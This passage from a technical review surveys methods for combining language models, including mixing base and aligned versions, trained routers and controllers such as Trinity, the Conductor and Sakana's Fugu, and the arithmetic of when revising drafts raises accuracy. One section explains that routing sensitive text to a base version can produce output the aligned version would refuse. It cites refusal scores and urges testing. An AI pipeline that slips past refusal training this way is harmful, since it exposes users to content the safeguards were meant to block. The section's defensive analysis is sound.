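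- **Entropy:** use the base version if its predictions are spread widely over many tokens.
- **Punctuation:** use the aligned version if its first choice is punctuation or formatting.
- **Function words:** use the aligned version for words such as "and" or "if".

The best combination applied the punctuation rule first, then the probability rule. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the reply has reached "You could visit". If the base version's most likely destination has a probability of 12%, which is below γ, the base version supplies the destination. The aligned version might then supply the full stop. A developer can raise γ for more variety or lower it for higher quality.

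In response to uncertainty, STEER calls a stronger model because the small one may be about to make a mistake, while BACo calls the base version because several continuations may be equally good. A controller cannot distinguish these cases from a confidence score, so the right response depends on the task.

Wang, Yang and colleagues plotted variety against quality for each method at different settings and measured the area under the curve. BACo averaged 0.403 over three kinds of open-ended writing, compared with 0.261 for the best other method. On one set of prompts, four human raters gave BACo 4.04 out of 5 for quality and the aligned version 2.83. They also judged BACo's replies more varied 79% of the time.

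Random switching was a strong baseline, however, scoring 0.451 on the same prompts, compared with 0.474 for the best combination of rules. The probability rule alone (0.415) and the function-word rule alone (0.401) scored lower than random switching. Although random switching did poorly on some measures of variety in meaning, much of BACo's gain seems to come from mixing the two versions at all. BACo also tends to end answers too soon when its settings strongly favour the base version, because one of the versions may produce the end marker early.

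### Switch Generation: taking turns

Feng and colleagues use longer turns. In their method, Switch Generation, the pretrained, instruction-tuned and aligned versions write segments of 50 tokens. A fourth model, the switcher, reads the question and the answer so far, including which version wrote each part, and chooses which version writes the next segment. The aligned version always writes the first and last segments.

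To train the switcher, Feng and colleagues start with a partial answer written by randomly chosen versions. Each version adds one segment to it, and the researchers then complete each extended answer 32 times, switching versions at random. The version whose segment leads to the best average score becomes the correct choice for that example. With 10,000 examples per task, this takes 960,000 completed answers per task.

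Switch Generation had the best score on 13 of the 18 tasks, compared with the single versions and eight other ways of combining them. The table shows five tasks on which Feng and colleagues also tried random switching.

| Task | Best single version | Random switching | Trained switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 30.6 | 27.1 | 39.2 |
| Representing different views | 58.9 | 54.8 | 53.2 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 | 44.7 | 59.6 |
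| BIG-Bench Hard | 38.1 | 53.1 | 58.3 |
| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 31.2 | 27.9 | 37.7 |

Training the switcher helped on four of the five tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, random switching alone produced about three quarters of the gain over the best single version, so most of that gain did not depend on choosing well.

On three tasks, Switch Generation solved 10.7% of the problems after all three versions had failed them alone, but it failed 8.2% that at least one version had solved. Switching can therefore do better here than an oracle that picks one version for the whole answer. Some of these gains and losses may be luck, since the switcher chooses versions partly at random.

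Running three versions and a switcher takes a lot of compute. Feng and colleagues also trained the aligned version on the mixed answers. The retrained model kept 58% of the gain and took a quarter of the compute to run.

### When an early mistake shapes the rest

Each model's output becomes context for the next, so a single wrong word can spoil an answer. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a farmer who feeds 20 chickens three cups each per day. After 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, the question is how much is left for the last meal. Under Co-LLM, the answer began with the chickens needing 60 cups "for the", and the small model added "morning". The answer then assigned another 60 cups to the afternoon and finished with 120. Under CITER, the large model wrote "day" instead, and the answer correctly reached 60 − 40 = 20.

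The methods differ in whether they can undo such a mistake. TRIM and R2R replace a doubtful step or token before the answer continues. STEER can replace only the first step. After that, a low-confidence step stays in the text and the large model writes the next one. The large model then has to correct any mistake in the earlier step, and it is less likely to do so if it tends to make the same mistake itself.

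A mistake that gets past the check is harder to deal with. TRIM's planning method assumes that a solution can never recover from one, so it stops calling the strong model. This saves money if the assumption is right, but a strong model that can spot and fix earlier errors might still have corrected the answer. STEER has no such rule. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) notes that it models each step independently. Lee and colleagues found that the large model wrote a greater share of the steps in wrong solutions than in right ones. They take this as a sign that STEER detects problems it cannot solve, but it also means that much of the extra computation goes into answers that are still wrong.

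### When the base version writes what the aligned one would refuse

Mixing versions carries another risk, because a base version has had little or no training in refusing harmful requests. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the base version scored 11.9 on CocoNot and the aligned version scored 53.1. If the controller assigns a sensitive passage to the base version, that version may write something the aligned version would have refused to write.

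The opening of an answer seems to matter most. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a small aligned model start each answer and a large base model continue it. The base model took over once it gave the small model's words a high enough probability, averaged over six tokens. On a test of harmlessness, a scoring model rated the answers above reference replies 98.2% of the time, compared with 47.0% when the base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote everything. The small model could write up to 512 tokens before handing over, and answers in that test were limited to 512 tokens, so the result does not show that a short, safe opening is enough.

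BACo does nearly the reverse, using the base version most at the start of an answer and less as the answer goes on. Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that greater variety could increase harmful output, and they recommend content filters. Their main tests measure variety, quality and accuracy but not refusals, so they do not show whether BACo makes harmful answers more common.

Feng and colleagues did test refusals, using CocoNot as one of their 18 tasks. Among other ways of combining the three versions, merging their next-token predictions scored 16.7 on CocoNot, far below the aligned version, while averaging their weights scored 66.0, above all three. For Switch Generation, they report an average gain of 6.6 points across a group of tasks that includes CocoNot. That average could hide a fall in refusals, so a developer should check the CocoNot score separately.

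The studies of TRIM, STEER, R2R and CITER tested tasks such as maths, coding and question answering, but not whether the models refused harmful requests. Their small models were usually instruction-tuned, but a small model may still refuse less reliably than the large one it replaces. A developer can test this by sending the same harmful requests to each model alone and to the combination at every threshold they plan to use.

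## Training a controller

A developer can train a controller on complete runs of the pipeline, using a program to mark each final answer right or wrong. Each run takes several model calls but yields only one result. If a weak model drafts a query, a strong model repairs it, and the final answer is right, the result does not show whether choosing the weak model was a sensible saving or a mistake that the repair happened to fix. Working out how much each choice contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

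### Dividing the credit

Many systems train with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that runs each question several times and compares the results. If run i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes the choices in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four runs succeed, the successful ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the controller learns nothing from that question.

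Every choice in a run gets the same advantage, including a bad choice that a later stage corrected. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) notes that this leaves early choices of model and decisions to repair without their own signal. It instead gives each turn part of the final reward and compares that turn with similar turns in other runs of the same question.

*TRACE* (2026) trains agents that use tools by crediting each turn with the change it makes in the estimated chance of success. A turn that raises the estimate from 40% to 70% earns 0.3, so the method depends on the estimates being accurate.

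*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) passes the reward backwards through the run. The agent acting at turn t passes on a share bₜ of the value that reaches it and keeps the rest. This share comes from the agent's bid for the turn. With three turns, a final reward of 1 and every bₜ equal to 0.5, the last agent gets 0.5, the middle one 0.25 and the first 0.125. Early choices can therefore receive a weak signal.

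Extra runs can separate the effects of a controller's choices more directly. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) divides each task in several ways and tries several plans for each division. Suppose the plans for division A score 1, 1 and 0, and those for division B score 0, 0 and 1. Comparing the plans within A shows that its third plan was poor, while the averages (0.67 and 0.33) suggest that A is the better division. This clearer signal takes six runs on a single question.

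### TRINITY: choosing a model and a role

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, avoided dividing the credit at all. Their controller, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, consists of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and a small output layer. At each turn it reads the question and everything written so far, then picks one of seven models and one of three roles:

- A thinker plans or criticises.
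- A worker writes part of the solution.
- A verifier accepts the solution or asks for changes.

The run ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns. The verifier is also a model from the pool, so it can accept a wrong answer.

The system discards any text the small model writes and uses only its internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers. The output layer turns these into ten scores, seven for the models and three for the roles, using 10,240 trainable weights. Training also adjusts 9,216 scaling factors inside the small model.

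To train these numbers, Xu and colleagues used an evolutionary search:

1. Make about 32 copies of the current controller, each with small random changes.
2. Run the pipeline 16 times with each copy and average the results.
3. Combine the best copies, giving more weight to the better ones, to form the next controller.
4. Adjust how large the random changes should be for each number, and repeat.

The search compares copies by their overall results, so it doesn't require working out which choice in a run earned the reward. One round takes 32 × 16 = 512 runs. Sixty rounds, the length of the matched reinforcement learning test, would take about 31,000 runs and up to 154,000 model calls.

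Xu and colleagues compared four training methods, including supervised training, REINFORCE and random search. Supervised training trains the controller to reproduce labels that name the best model for each question. REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, makes choices from successful runs more likely. Random search tries many settings and keeps the best.

| Training method | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MATH-500 | MMLU (general knowledge) | RLPR (general reasoning) |
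|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 61.5% | 88.0% | 91.6% | 40.1% |
| Supervised training | 59.2% | 78.6% | 90.6% | 36.0% |
| Random search | 37.4% | 79.4% | 89.7% | 34.5% |
| REINFORCE | 25.3% | 45.9% | 50.0% | 26.6% |

The comparison with supervised training is somewhat uneven, because the supervised version trained only the output layer and learned to choose a model but not a role. When evolutionary search also left the inside of the small model unchanged, it averaged 67.9%, against 66.1% for supervised training, but it did worse on LiveCodeBench (55.7% against 59.2%). The supervised labels were also noisy, because ties between models were broken at random.

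Xu and colleagues argue that labelling choices over several turns would take too many model calls. Labelling one choice for each of 7,000 questions took 147,000 calls, because each of seven models was run three times per question. Trying every sequence of models and roles over five turns would take about 86 billion. But labels can be made without trying every sequence. Feng's team trained the switcher in Switch Generation by completing partial answers at random, and VineLM estimates success rates from a small sample of runs.

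### What the roles and the choice of model add

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of Trinity to see what each contributed. The average covers the four tests in the table above.

| Version | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Full Trinity | 61.5% | 70.4% |
| No thinker role | 57.8% | 68.7% |
| No roles | 58.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 only, with roles | 59.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only, with roles | 46.5% | 63.0% |
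| Claude Sonnet 4 only, with roles | 39.1% | 61.1% |

Roles add 3.4 points on average, and choosing between models adds 4.5 points over using GPT-5 throughout. On LiveCodeBench, choosing between models adds only 1.9 points, or about three of the 175 questions.

Much of the gain from choosing models could come from recognising the type of task. Using the best single model for each test, with roles, would average 69.1%, about 70% of the way from GPT-5's average to Trinity's, although choosing those models by their test scores inflates this figure. Trinity has the information to sort questions by task, because a simple classifier using the small model's internal state could identify which of the four tests a question came from with 100% accuracy. This fits Lee's finding that a fixed list by task type recovers most of the oracle gap.

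Trinity matched or beat every model in its pool on four tests it had not trained on, but its leads were small. On the AIME maths competition, it led by 3.3 points, or one question out of 30.

### The Conductor: writing the instructions

Trinity's roles come with fixed prompts. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to write the prompts too. For each question, it writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, a model to carry it out, and an access list showing which earlier results that model may read.

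One problem is to write a program that counts certain sections of a list. The Conductor assigns one model to devise an efficient algorithm and another to write it in Python, and gives the second model access to the first one's answer. It can also leave several models' access lists empty so that they attempt a problem independently, then have another model compare their answers.

Training uses GRPO with three possible rewards:

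- 0 if the software cannot read the plan
- 0.5 if the plan is readable but the final answer is wrong
- 1 if the answer is right

Giving half the reward for a readable plan helps the model learn the format. Once every plan for a question is readable, the advantage depends only on which answers are right. Training took 200 rounds, each with 64 plans for each of four questions, or 51,200 plans in all. At three steps per plan, the Conductor's eventual average, that is roughly 150,000 model calls, about as many as Trinity's search used.

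The Conductor learned to write longer plans for harder tasks, usually one or two steps for MMLU and three or four for LiveCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, its best plans had Gemini and Claude work out the approach and GPT-5 write the final program. Plans that used GPT-5 as the planner did much worse.

The 7-billion-parameter controller's choice of models explains only part of its success. A 3-billion-parameter version learned to use the same models in the same proportions but scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger version's better instructions. A developer could test this by keeping the smaller version's choice of models and replacing its instructions with the larger version's.

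The Conductor scored 64.3% on LiveCodeBench when the example plans in its training prompt came from unrelated tasks, and 58.3% when they came from the same kinds of task. The team suspects that familiar examples made it more likely to copy a plan instead of trying others.

The basic Conductor writes its whole plan before any model starts work. A later version can read the result and write a second plan. This raised the average score on three unfamiliar tests from 61.9% to 63.0%, with less than twice as many model calls. Most of the gain came from BigCodeBench, a programming test where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly and the second plans switched to Claude and Gemini.

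### Fugu: from research to products

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (June 2026) describes two products based on this research. Fugu builds on Trinity and picks one worker for each input, without assigning roles. Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor and writes workflows of up to five steps. Users call either product as if it were a single model.

Fugu's training begins with questions that have known answers. Every worker answers each question several times, and the training labels reflect how often each one succeeds. If worker j's average reward is r̄ⱼ, its share of the label is

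pⱼ = exp(r̄ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ/τ),

where the sum covers all the workers and τ controls how strongly the label favours the best one. Suppose three workers average 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. With τ = 0.2, their shares are 62%, 37% and 1%. A label naming only the winner would treat the second worker as no better than the third. These "soft" labels show that the first two are nearly interchangeable and that the third is a bad choice.

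The next stage of training uses whole sessions from the coding-agent tools Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Fugu chooses a worker at each turn, and the reward is 1 if the session completes the task and 0 otherwise. Sakana AI uses Trinity's evolutionary search, starting from the controller trained on soft labels. This stage can reveal that a model plans well but handles tools badly, which single questions would not show.

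In one session, GPT-5.5 began merging two versions of a program. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which resolved it and found the rule the program was meant to follow.

Fugu-Ultra uses the Conductor's rewards and GRPO. It hides each worker's tool history from the others in the same workflow, except for results on their access lists. Without this restriction, later workers tend to follow the first one's approach and add little. Workers can still see the history of earlier workflows in the conversation, so they don't have to find the same files again.

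The table compares both products with the best of three leading models in their pool. The results are the developer's own, and the figures for the other models come from their providers where available, so the test conditions may differ.

| Test | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra | Best worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
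| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Each product beat all three workers on seven of the report's 11 tests. This is a demanding comparison, because to match the best worker on each test, a user would have to know in advance which worker is best at each kind of task. But on SWE-Bench Pro, always using Opus would have beaten Fugu by 10 points. The table of scores doesn't include costs, so it isn't enough to determine whether either product beats a random mix of its workers.

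Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, lists later versions, including Fugu Ultra v2.0, Fugu Max (which uses the largest pool) and Fugu Cyber (for computer security).

### When a controller sends everything to one model

Routing collapse, in which a router overuses one model, can favour either a cheap model or an expensive one. In Trinity's tests, random search often settled on a single model or role. REINFORCE had the opposite problem and still chose models almost equally often after training.

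Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, studied collapse in routers that choose between four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model. Their labels named the smallest model that answered each question well, and for 79.3% of the training questions that was the smallest of the four. All three routers they trained learned to pick it almost every time:

| Router or test | Accuracy at predicting the label |
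|---|---|
| Always pick the smallest model | 79.3% |
| Simple classifier using features such as question length | 79.27% |
| Small neural network using the same features | 79.30% |
| DistilBERT, a small language model that reads the question | 79.40% |
| Classifier given random numbers instead of features | 79.30% |
| Classifier trained on shuffled labels | 79.30% |

The router was 79% accurate on 3,000 test questions, but this does not show that it could choose between models. Of its 622 errors, 621 came from picking too small a model and one from picking too large a model.

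On medical questions, the router's choices led to correct answers 39% of the time, while the largest model answered correctly 83% of the time. One question was about which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needed. The router chose the smallest model, which answered "rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. Two of the larger models answered correctly.

Garg and Sagtani blame the unbalanced labels. When they gave the rarer labels more weight, the simple classifier began to pick all four models. They conclude that the task is learnable, but the evidence is weak. The reweighted classifier identified 47%, 13%, 9% and 55% of the questions best suited to each of the four sizes. That averages 31%, compared with 25% for guessing evenly among them.

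The weights should reflect what each mistake costs. With only two models, suppose missing a necessary escalation is ten times as bad as making a needless one. If p is the chance that the small model fails and the large one succeeds, escalation is worthwhile when

10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 (about 9%).

A router with no useful information about individual questions would estimate p at about 21% for every question in this test and escalate them all. Reweighting alone can therefore replace one kind of collapse with another. The router also needs information that separates easy questions from hard ones, such as the draft or an error message.

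In this study, another language model graded the answers. Its grading put the largest Gemma at 58.3% on MMLU, while checking the letters Gemma chose gave 82.1%. Training labels based on those grades would miss many questions on which the larger model helps.

*Breaking the Tie* (2026) also traces collapse to noisy labels. It groups similar questions and gives each group soft labels based on how the models perform across it, so one lucky answer has less influence. This should make the labels steadier, but it also removes differences between questions in the same group. Routers struggled to learn those differences in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

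### Training the models to work under a controller

All these methods keep the working models fixed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the gains from Puppeteer, an early trained controller from 2025, were therefore limited by the skills already in its pool. A developer with access to a model's weights can also train that model to do its jobs in the pipeline better.

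*Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (July 2026) tests this with a method called CALM. Its "controllers" are fixed workflows, such as draft-criticise-revise or a debate followed by a judgement. One model plays every role, so none of them chooses between models. CALM trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on school maths problems, using a randomly chosen workflow at each training step. It rewarded correct final answers and gave small penalties for badly formatted output at any turn.

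The table compares this with training on a single workflow. "New combinations" are workflows that combine roles from training in new ways, and "new roles" are workflows with roles that did not appear in training.

| Training | Six training workflows | New combinations | New roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 43.4% | 58.1% |
| Answering in one call, with reasoning | 71.0% | 67.9% | 74.9% |
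| Debate only | 55.4% | 55.8% | 69.8% |
| Draft-criticise-revise only | 36.3% | 45.8% | 53.5% |
| All six workflows mixed (CALM) | 73.5% | 70.3% | 75.7% |

Training on one workflow can make a model too specialised. The debate-trained model scored 71.9% in debates but 40.9% when it had to answer in one call. CALM avoided this, but it scored just 0.8 to 2.5 points higher than the model trained only to answer in one call. A version that gave different roles more equal influence during training did slightly better on familiar workflows (73.7%) but fell to 69.9% with new roles.

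Even after this training, CALM's mixed version scored lower with draft-criticise-revise (66.1%) than in one call (76.5%). Credit assignment was also a problem, because the training signal for several turns came from one result. Training eventually became unstable, so the researchers had to use an earlier checkpoint for the draft-criticise-revise model.

The results support training a model on several workflows if a controller will use it in several ways. They do not show what happens when the controller and the models learn together and each has to adapt to changes in the other.

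### Comparisons at equal computing cost

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with multi-agent systems, giving both the same number of thinking tokens. It tested five multi-agent arrangements, including debate and splitting a question into parts, with models from three families. On questions that require combining several facts, the single agent matched or beat the multi-agent systems, unless it had trouble using a long context. None of the five arrangements had a trained controller, so the result does not rule out a benefit from training one.

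Trinity's tests gave each single model five times the usual output limit, but this did not ensure that the model wrote as much as Trinity. On MATH-500, GPT-5 wrote an average of 221 tokens under the higher limit, while Trinity wrote 2,853.

Gemini 2.5 Pro offers a closer comparison. Averaged over the four tests used to develop both controllers, the results were:

| System | Tokens written per question | Score |
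|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, higher limit | 2,068 | 67.6% |
| Trinity | 2,048 | 70.4% |
| Conductor | about 1,820 | 72.4% |

The two controllers therefore beat a strong single model by 2.8 and 4.8 points with about as much generated text. This comparison of text length leaves out the text the models read and the differences in the models' prices.

The tests also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which may have made extra turns more useful than usual. When Nielsen and colleagues let the models reason at length, the Conductor's lead over the best single model on the same four tests shrank to 1.1 points (80.5% against 79.4% for GPT-5). The researchers did not match costs in that comparison.

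A majority vote over several answers from one model can also compete with a controller. On MMLU, a vote over five Gemini answers scored 91.57%, and Trinity scored 91.56%. The Conductor scored 93.1% at 0.9 cents per question, compared with 1.7 cents for the five Gemini answers. A single GPT-5 answer scored 89.8% at about a third of the Conductor's cost.

Some of the benefit of a controller may not require training. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) used one model as both manager and worker, with a fixed prompt for each role and shared files for plans, notes and code. On 100 hard programming problems, this raised the scores of five models by 3.6 to 25.6 points. It also roughly tripled the cost, and the team did not compare it with a single model using the same number of tokens.

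Qwen3.8-27B gained the most, rising from 66.8% to 92.4%. About 5.6 points of the gain came from problems where its single attempt produced no code, often because it ran out of tokens. Unlike the single call, the managed version could also run sample tests on 73 of the 100 problems.

Even so, a cheap model with a manager can solve about as many problems as a stronger model and cost less. GPT-5.6 Luna with a manager solved 81.2% of the problems for $1.50, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, called once per problem, solved 80.8% for $3.41.

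An untrained manager does not always work this well. When Xu and colleagues used Gemini to choose Trinity's models and roles, the four scores in their table averaged 53.8%, well below Gemini's score alone. Managing seven different models may be harder than dividing work between copies of one. A developer can measure what training adds by giving a trained controller and an untrained manager the same pool of models, tests and spending limit.

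## Deciding whether to revise a draft

In a pipeline that revises drafts, any controller, trained or not, has to decide whether to send each draft to the reviser, usually without information on whether the draft is correct.

### Repair rate, break rate and the break-even point

Let a be the share of drafts that are right. The repair rate, f, is the share of wrong drafts that a revision makes right. The break rate, b, is the share of right drafts that a revision makes wrong. If the pipeline revises everything, its final accuracy is the share of right drafts that survive plus the share of wrong drafts that the reviser repairs:

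a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

The change in accuracy is therefore (1 − a)f − ab, and revision helps only if

a < f/(f + b).

Suppose a reviser repairs 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 5% of right ones. Revising every draft then raises accuracy only if fewer than about 86% of the drafts are right, which is the break-even point. If 80 of 100 drafts are right, the reviser repairs 6 and breaks 4 on average, and accuracy rises to 82%. If 90 are right, it repairs 3 and breaks 4.5, and accuracy falls to 88.5%.

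Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and shows how quickly it becomes stricter as the share of right drafts rises. The repair rate has to be more than 3 times the break rate when 75% of drafts are right, and more than 19 times when 95% are right. At 95%, a reviser that breaks more than 1 in 19 right drafts lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

### REIN's repair and break rates

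*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to draft, criticise and revise in a single call. The model writes its reasoning, assesses whether that reasoning is reliable, then gives a final answer, which can be "I don't know". The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B's drafts on four sets of maths and common-sense questions.

| Draft | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | "I don't know" | Total |
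|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,399 | 22 | 33 | 2,454 |
| Wrong | 82 | 455 | 210 | 747 |

Revision corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts, a repair rate of 11.0%. The paper reports that it spoiled 22 of 2,454 correct drafts, a break rate of 0.9%. At those rates, revision raises accuracy as long as fewer than about 92% of drafts are correct, and here 77% were.

That break rate leaves out the 33 right drafts that became "I don't know", although a user who wanted an answer has lost those too. Counting them as broken raises the break rate to 2.2% and lowers the break-even point to about 83%. The net gain is then only 27 right answers, or 0.8 percentage points. REIN had a much larger effect on wrong answers, which fell from 747 to 477, mainly because the model withdrew 210 of them. That reduction is valuable if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

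Neither break-even point applies automatically to other work, because the rates change with the tasks. The REIN model answered "I don't know" to 2.1% of two-step maths problems but to 14.8% of those with five or more steps. A drafter that is right 92% of the time is probably facing easier questions or is a stronger model, and its errors may be harder to repair. In controlled arithmetic tests, Reitich found that rates measured on one mix of easy and hard problems could give poor predictions for another. Measuring the rates separately for each level of difficulty reduced the average prediction error.

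### Ordinary models revising without outside feedback

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers without new information. The tasks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school maths) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from given correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The break-even points below are calculated from Zhang's counts.

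| Model and task | Drafts right | Repair rate | Break rate | Break-even point | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models fix wrong answers at the same rate when they revise. The smaller model changes right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but revision still improves its overall accuracy because it has so few right answers to begin with.

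However, its drafts were suspiciously poor. Huang and colleagues measured 81.6% for the same model on GSM8K, so much of the 25.5-point gain may come from a first prompt that suited the model badly. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes another way to overestimate repairs. If the marking program can find the answer in the second reply but not the first, it records a repair even though only the format has changed. A developer can avoid this by counting unreadable answers separately.

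Stronger models have less to gain from revising. In a test from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K questions right at first and 183 after reconsidering. Reitich points out that only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers used the answer key to decide which answers to revise, the score rose to 195, so GPT-4 corrected four of the nine.

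The wording of a revision request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it the least. Instructions that pressed the models harder to change their answers added more new errors than repairs.

### Adding a critic

A critic can reduce the damage by choosing which drafts to revise. Suppose it flags a share t of the wrong drafts and a share u of the right ones, and the pipeline revises only those. Accuracy becomes

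a′ = a(1 − ub) + (1 − a)tf.

Revision now helps if t/u is greater than ab/((1 − a)f). The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 90% of drafts are right, f is 30% and b is 5%, so t/u has to exceed 1.5.

| Critic | Wrong drafts flagged (t) | Right drafts flagged (u) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: revise everything | 100% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Flags at random | 40% | 40% | 89.4% |
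| Too suspicious | 90% | 60% | 90.0% |
| Very cautious | 40% | 2% | 91.1% |
| Fairly accurate | 70% | 8% | 91.7% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 93.0% |

The suspicious critic catches nearly every error, but its false alarms cancel the gain. A low false-alarm rate (u) matters a lot when most drafts are right, because u applies to the right drafts and the catch rate (t) applies only to the much smaller number of wrong ones. If most drafts are wrong, catching more errors is worth some false alarms.

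Even with the perfect critic, 7% of answers stay wrong because the reviser cannot repair them. Raising the repair rate from 30% to 50% while keeping the "fairly accurate" critic would make 93.1% of answers correct, slightly more than the 93% with the perfect critic and the original reviser.

The critic can also be a classifier instead of a language model. Zhang trained classifiers to decide whether to revise, using features of the first answer such as its confidence and format. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% after revising all of them and 86.0% when a classifier chose which to revise. On Corr2Cause, however, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised everything, but stayed at 56.1% with the classifier. A useful classifier therefore has to beat both keeping every draft and revising every draft. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because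 the surviving records do not establish that the classifiers were chosen without using the test data.

These calculations treat a repair and a break as equally important. Zhang suggests weighting each break by a factor λ, which changes the break-even point for revising everything to f/(f + λb). If a break is twice as bad as a missed repair (λ = 2), revising every draft with the reviser in the example is worthwhile only when fewer than 75% of drafts are right.

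### Choosing the critic and the reviser

A good critic recognises errors without raising false alarms. Revising well requires enough knowledge to find the right answer, and also leaving correct work alone. One model may have only some of these abilities.

REIN's model was much better at rejecting wrong drafts than at repairing them. Its assessments rejected 85–91% of wrong drafts, depending on the test set, but it repaired only 11% of them overall. In one example, the model's draft gave only 2 as a root of x² − 4 = 0. Its assessment correctly listed both roots, 2 and −2, but its final answer was still 2.

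*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) separated judging an answer from repairing it by telling five models whether their first answers to multiple-choice questions were wrong. With this perfect feedback, the models kept 97–99.9% of their right answers and scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when they judged their own answers. Much of the gain came from leaving right answers alone, while the ability to repair wrong ones varied from model to model. The questions had four options, so a model that guessed among the other three after a wrong answer would repair a third of its errors on average. On a yes-or-no question, switching the answer repairs every error. A developer should therefore measure the repair rate on the kind of output the pipeline will produce.

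A model that drafts well may need a different model to correct its mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and an older Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6–1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. A suggested reason is that stronger models avoid the easy errors, so the ones they make are deeper. Detecting errors was a separate skill from correcting them, with GPT-3.5 detecting 82% of its errors and Claude only 10%.

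It also matters which of two models helps the other. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solve 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then after reading the other's solution.

| Model giving the final answer | Alone | After reading the other's solution | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 83.8% | 67.4% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 85.2% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 |

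Revision raised Mistral's score by more than 50 points, but Llama alone scored 83.8%. The two-model pipeline solved only seven more problems than Llama, a gain of 1.4 points, and needed a second call.

Giving a reviser more material can also increase the break rate. In another of Reitich's tests, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it received only the program and the task, and 100 when it also received material written by another model.

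### Pipelines in which revision lowered accuracy

Two pipelines that use diffusion language models show how badly a poor reviser or an overactive editor can do. These models fill in blanked-out words over several passes, using the text on both sides. The pipelines' rates may not hold for ordinary models, which write from left to right, but the accuracy formulas apply to both kinds of model.

In *Speculative Refinement* (Gupta, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary model, Phi-2, wrote the drafts and a diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, revised them. The pipeline blanked out the 60% of tokens with the lowest confidence scores from Phi-2, the tokens near numbers, and everything after the 150th token. LLaDA then filled in the gaps.

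| Task | Phi-2's drafts | LLaDA alone | Revised drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 82.8% | 66.0% | 80.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.5% | 8.7% | 25.6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 43.0% | 7.2% | 33.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 47.4% | 44.8% | 54.3% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 5.2% | 22.3% | 21.4% |

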